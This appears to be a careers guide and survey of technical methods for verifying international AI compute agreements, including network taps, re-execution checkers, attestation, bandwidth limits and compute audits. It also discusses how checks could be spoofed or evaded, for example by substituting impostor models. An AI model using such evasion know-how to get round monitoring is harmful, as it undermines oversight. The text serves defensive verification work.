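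Wiping 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours. That figure is also an extrapolation. Amodo's test disk was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 when Amodo filled it, so writing one terabyte took over an hour and a half. Few operators would often accept a day of downtime, so Amodo plans to test writing to several disks in parallel and wiping only part of a system at a time. Amodo thinks it can reduce the memory that a wipe can't reach to less than one gigabyte, but it hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the network switches.

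### Checks that need less equipment

A rule that bans large-scale training but allows inference could be easier to check. Large training runs use many copies of a model, which have to share their updates after every step, while copies that only answer questions don't need to communicate. Limiting the traffic between groups of chips would therefore greatly slow training without affecting most inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that for a model like DeepSeek-R1, each group needs to exchange roughly 100 gigabytes per second in training and one megabyte per second in inference.

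They tested the idea under the supervision of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes, close to their proposed limit of one megabyte. They also tried a training method that shares updates only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but the remaining bursts were easy to detect.

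Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because A's computers do the measuring. Separate hardware could fix that, and they report that Amodo has prototyped a limiter for single trays of chips. Reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work, is a more serious problem because it produces comparatively little of the traffic that the limit is meant to block.

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or settings. This reveals very little, and some AI chips already offer it. But B has to trust the company that made the chip and be sure that nobody has extracted the signing key. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Attestation seems more useful between companies and regulators in one country than between A and B.

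Power use and other physical signals may show roughly what a chip is doing. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI model classified work as training or inference from records of power, temperature and memory use. Timing can show where data are stored, since a server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while another server's takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference. Signals like these also can't show whether A is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

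Companies could start keeping audited accounts of their compute almost immediately. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off depends on such accounts, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. He also wants to limit research as well as training runs, because if developers keep finding better algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when training resumes.

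A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company would log the chips, time, person responsible and code or model involved in every job. The company might publish totals every two weeks. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is still large. For a company with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do half of Grok 4's training run in a month at full speed.

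| Method | What B learns | What B has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and re-execution | Whether sampled work matches A's declaration and the rules | Its own chips, the inspected optical parts and the guards | Many parts exist; a pilot is under way |
| Attestation | A chip's identity, software or settings | The chip's maker and the secrecy of its key | Available in some chips, but hard for rivals to trust |
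| Power and timing | The rough type of work, or where data are stored | The sensors and the interpretation of their signals | Early experiments |
| Bandwidth limits | How much traffic passes between groups of chips | The device that measures or limits the traffic | Weeks for simple software, longer for a secure version |
| Memory wiping | That memory held almost nothing else at one moment | Its own timing and its list of A's memory | Small tests |
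| Audited accounts | How a company divides its compute | The company's records and the auditor | Could begin voluntarily, with weak checks |

### Retrofits before new chips

Chip makers could build some of these checks into future products, but Fist estimates that these chips would take at least two years to make up most of the world's compute. So most of this work focuses on retrofits. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install in weeks or months.

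Taps at a data centre's outer links are the easiest to retrofit, and the German stock exchange already uses similar taps to record its trading traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. This estimate leaves out the guards, the shielding and the sealed facility, and it depends on how much traffic crosses these links, which is still uncertain.

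Optical taps on the much busier links inside the data centre would cost about 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the site itself, and would probably record only random samples. Splitting the light also weakens it, and engineers don't yet know whether the fastest links can tolerate that. Copper cables are harder to tap because no simple splitter works on them. Cankaya expects that manufacturing of copper taps couldn't start for at least a year.

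Two test projects should replace some of these estimates with measurements. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results even when they are bad. Amodo describes both projects as under way but gives no results.

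DiFR checks inference. Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's effort into such checks in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checks on inference could support a complete pause in training. But A and B have agreed to a cap, which lets smaller training runs continue, so they also need a way to check training. To do this with taps, they would have to either monitor a whole training cluster as one unit or tap the busy inner links.

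How much of this technology an agreement would need depends partly on how much access the states will accept. In their overview, written at MIRI, Scher and Thiergart find that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet, but that access for inspectors can often replace them. If A and B were frightened enough, they could begin by placing inspectors in each other's data centres. But this would expose secrets, which Cankaya's design tries to avoid.

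In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a government that controls both the site and its staff might defeat several layers at once. Many of the devices also still need to be built and tested.

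The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It considers rules on AI in weapons and mobile devices much harder to verify. A drone or a phone can run a finished model on its own chip, so B has no data centre to inspect or cable to tap.

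## How to start working on verification

Engineers with no AI safety experience could help finish much of the equipment that Cankaya describes. People could also do some of the work from home, because 11 of the 17 engineering tasks that Amodo has graded can at least be started in software, according to *Fides*, an open-source program for testing verification ideas.

### Which skills fit which problems

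Network engineers and people who program FPGAs, chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture, could work on taps. People who have built hardware for high-frequency trading would probably learn this quickly, since they already process fast network traffic with very little delay. The main difficulties are tapping copper cables and the fastest optical links. Cankaya and colleagues expect a first demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a little for parts. Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed building such devices from programmable network cards, which are easier to work with, or from FPGAs, which are more secure.

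Machine-learning systems engineers, who make models run efficiently on many chips, could work on re-execution. They could extend Cankaya's exact arithmetic to the largest open models, which run on many chips at once. Re-executing training is further behind, especially for reinforcement learning.

Cryptographers could work on checks that reveal nothing beyond whether a claim is true. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B", to be used if they mature. One well-defined task is to make the proofs reproduce the rounding of real AI chips. Another is to find a test that nobody can fool for checking Shavit's training transcripts.

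For hardware-security specialists, the most detailed list of problems is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a 2025 call from an organisation that advises donors. Longview wanted secure enclosures that fit around Nvidia chips already in use. A designer has to decide whether to enclose a single chip, a tray or a whole rack, and the enclosure has to leave room for cooling and let technicians make repairs. Against a covert adversary, an enclosure that can be opened is good enough if opening it would probably leave evidence.

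The field also needs people who are good at breaking such devices. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo graded adversarial testing as one of the least developed parts of the field.

None of this work requires a background in AI safety, and only re-execution requires much knowledge of AI. The opponent may be unfamiliar, because it is a government that owns the building and has time to study the equipment. Looking for mistakes in an existing design is an easy way to get used to thinking about such an opponent. Cankaya's *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites readers to look for mistakes in its design before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

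Arms-control specialists could write the inspection rules. Cankaya's draft doesn't settle how much notice inspectors must give, what they may carry into a data centre, or what A must disclose after an alarm. Around 1988 to 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, cites this precedent and suggests similar exercises in British data centres. They could begin without a treaty or a foreign partner, and people who have planned real inspections would be the obvious choice to design them.

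China specialists could help start joint research. The November paper by Shih and colleagues shows that Chinese and American authors can at least write a paper together. Joint experiments would be harder, because both governments restrict what their engineers may share about chips and security. Someone who knows both systems could find experiments that both governments would allow.

The field also has too few standards. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argues that much of the technology for verifying a data centre already exists as separate components, but that governments can't require it or make agreements about it until precise standards define it. People who have written standards for other industries could do this work.

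### Where people do this work

Verification has few employers. Milton counts fewer than a dozen technical projects worldwide, and fewer than three of them have more than five full-time staff.

| Place | What it does on verification |
|---|---|
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | Designs verification systems, studies possible treaties and supervises outside projects |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Publishes research on network taps and on which agreements states could verify |
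| Safe AI Forum | Publishes research by Chinese and Western authors together |
| Future of Life Institute | Initiated the Berkeley workshop |
| Amodo | Builds prototypes and runs a pilot in Sheffield |
| Lucid Computing | Runs a European test site with an independent red team |
| TamperSec | Works on protecting AI hardware from physical tampering |
| IFP, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Study policy and make recommendations to governments |

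Universities and arms-control centres also do some of the work on verification. For example, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies helped produce *Verification for International AI Governance*.

Governments have done less. A United Nations brief from a scientific advisory board, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), explains why compute is a good thing to check. A government-funded institute hosts Lucid's test site. Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, to start a verification team that would first review existing pilots, such as Amodo's. Milton admits that the proposal comes from a company that would benefit, and AISI doesn't seem to have announced such a team.

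The broadest recent invitation was *AI Verification*, a general job advertisement from Amodo Design. In July 2026, the company was seeking software, machine-learning, firmware and electrical engineers, as well as technical writers and governance researchers, to work in Sheffield or London. Applicants didn't have to choose a role.

MIRI ran its own fellowship in early 2026. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered eight weeks of mostly remote work at $1,200 a week. Applications have closed, but people can register their interest in later rounds. One of the fellowship's stated main goals is to find full-time staff, so it is partly a job trial. MIRI has also advertised for a *Technical Governance Researcher*. Job boards keep copies of such advertisements after the position has closed, so the employer's own site is the first place to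 check.

Another route is MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. Cankaya attended the Berkeley workshop as a MATS researcher. MIRI's podcast *International Coordination and the AI Off-Switch with Aaron Scher* (2026) ends with career advice.

Conferences are probably the quickest way to meet these people. On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a verification workshop alongside IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference. More than 100 researchers and engineers came, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The talks covered zero-knowledge proofs, re-execution and physical sensors, much of which would have been familiar to a security engineer.

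### Who pays for it

Two public calls for proposals offered money for this kind of hardware, and both have closed. Longview planned to award between $2 million and $10 million and took applications until 6 June 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million through *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which had a deadline of 6 October 2024. The fund wanted proposals for chips that could check their own compliance with agreed rules, and it accepted applications from individuals, charities and companies.

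The two calls total between $3 million and $14 million. Milton estimates that total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements is less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. These figures are compatible, though those for the calls are what the funders planned to spend rather than what they paid.

No funder seems to have opened a comparable call since July 2026, when the AI companies' employees asked for these tools. Milton has proposed that AISI run early grant rounds, perhaps with other public funders or philanthropists. For now, most newcomers would have to join an existing group or approach a funder directly.

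The old calls are still a useful guide to what funders want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for a delivery date and a clear test of success, such as a working prototype with a recorded demonstration. It sometimes offered extra money for finishing early. By default, it also required grantees to release their work as open source, which suits verification because states won't rely on equipment they can't examine.

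### A first project

Someone who knows how to program and can rent an AI chip by the hour can measure how much two honest runs of the same model differ. A checker has to tolerate at least that much difference, and any tolerance beyond it makes cheating easier.

The experiment needs a small open model and about a thousand varied prompts. The model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so that chance plays no part. The experimenter runs the prompts one at a time, records the answers, and then repeats the run with nothing changed. If the answers differ, some setting is still varying and the experimenter has to find it. Once the answers match, the experimenter changes only the batch size, then only the type of chip, then both.

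The experimenter can feed the recorded answer into the second set-up, compute which word that set-up would have chosen next at every position, and count the positions where the choice differs from the record. This is better than comparing the finished answers, which would exaggerate the differences because one changed word can change the rest of an answer. Repeating the count with substitutes, such as a compressed copy of the model or a smaller model from the same family, shows the differences the checker has to detect.

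Suppose that honest runs disagree at 0.2% of positions and a compressed copy at 2% (both numbers are invented). A 500-word answer would then contain one mismatch on average if it came from an honest run and ten if it came from the compressed copy. If mismatches occur independently, a checker that tolerates up to six will wrongly reject about one honest answer in 12,000 and accept 13% of the compressed copy's answers.

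Pooling ten answers raises the averages to ten and 100, and with a tolerance of 40, both kinds of error are rarer than one in a billion. But if only one of the ten answers came from the impostor, the average is 19 and the batch will almost always pass. Pooling would therefore suit a customer who suspects that a provider has replaced the model altogether. A state looking for rare violations has to judge answers one at a time, which requires a better score or exact arithmetic.

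A better score would use the probabilities of all possible next words instead of only the most likely word. DiFR does something like this. *Fides* contains small reimplementations of DiFR and TOPLOC, another published checker, and its version of DiFR needs no AI chip. The experimenter could run the same recordings through both and see which better separates honest runs from impostors.

Real mismatches probably cluster in certain answers, so the experimenter should measure the rate of false alarms instead of calculating it. One way is to set the tolerance using half of the prompts and test it on the other half. If none of n honest answers fails, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 answers, that limit is 0.1%, so a system that checks a million answers a day could still raise 1,000 false alarms a day. To show that it would raise at most one a day, the experimenter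 would need three million honest answers without a failure.

A table of honest and impostor differences for combinations of chips and software that nobody has compared would be worth a paper, provided that the code and data come with it. Confirming that chips round differently would not be enough, because everyone in the field knows that. The most valuable finding might be the negative result that two honest set-ups differ more than the real model and an impostor do, because then no tolerance on that score can work for those set-ups. Getting Cankaya's exact arithmetic to run on a much larger model would also be publishable.

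Amodo would be a good first recipient because its pilot uses DiFR. Cankaya at MIRI would be another. Lucid asks laboratories, governments and security researchers to suggest claims for its red team to test. *Fides* is also open to contributions. It currently runs on simulated records of chip activity, and replacing them with measurements from real chips would be a good second project.

### If no agreement comes

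An engineer who joins the field now could spend years on equipment that no government ever installs. An agreement could also be signed before the tools are ready. Lucid has given itself 18 months for a test with 16 chips, and says nobody has solved the problem of scaling up to 100,000. Not having the tools would be bad for the agreement, but the engineer's knowledge could still be useful. States in a hurry would rely heavily on inspectors, and would need people who understand what an inspector should look for in a data centre.

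The more ordinary risks are few employers, short grants and lower pay. MIRI's stipend works out to $30 an hour, well below what an experienced FPGA engineer can earn in finance. Someone with a family, or with a visa tied to a job, may reasonably decide that this is too little security.

Most of the technical skills have other uses, however, such as enforcing export controls. Longview wanted a prototype that could locate a chip by how fast it answers a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres from the server that sent the signal. This is accurate enough to show that a chip is in the wrong part of the world, but not to identify the building. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling give governments a reason to want such a tool whether or not they sign a treaty.

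Another way to start is to work on protecting model weights from theft. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. If a device limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, stealing 500 gigabytes would take almost six days. According to Longview's call, AI companies were already hiring people for hardware security.

Customers also want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. With an open model, they can run it themselves and compare the results, much as in the first project. With a closed model, they need a trusted outsider or an attestation from the chip. Aarne thinks commercial benefits like these are already driving the development of some of the technology.

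These alternatives make the career much safer for hardware-security and machine-learning engineers. They are less helpful to specialists in inspection rules for an AI treaty, though those specialists could work on other arms control treaties. They can also draw people away from the original problem, because a product that relies on trust in Nvidia's chips may suit companies but be of little use between A and B.

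Some people would probably do more good elsewhere. An engineer at a chip maker who can get a security feature into the next design should think hard before leaving, because outsiders have almost no influence on that decision. A diplomat or adviser whom leaders listen to may achieve more by persuading them to negotiate at all. Someone already doing good AI safety research would give up a lot by retraining in network hardware.

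Engineers are also in demand in other areas of AI safety. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic told Robert Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that in AI safety, "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". Anthropic hires such people, so Karnofsky may have an interest in saying this, but the point seems right. An engineer should therefore compare verification with other safety work, not only with an ordinary job. The first project takes a few weekends and some rented computing time, so anyone who is unsure can try it before resigning.
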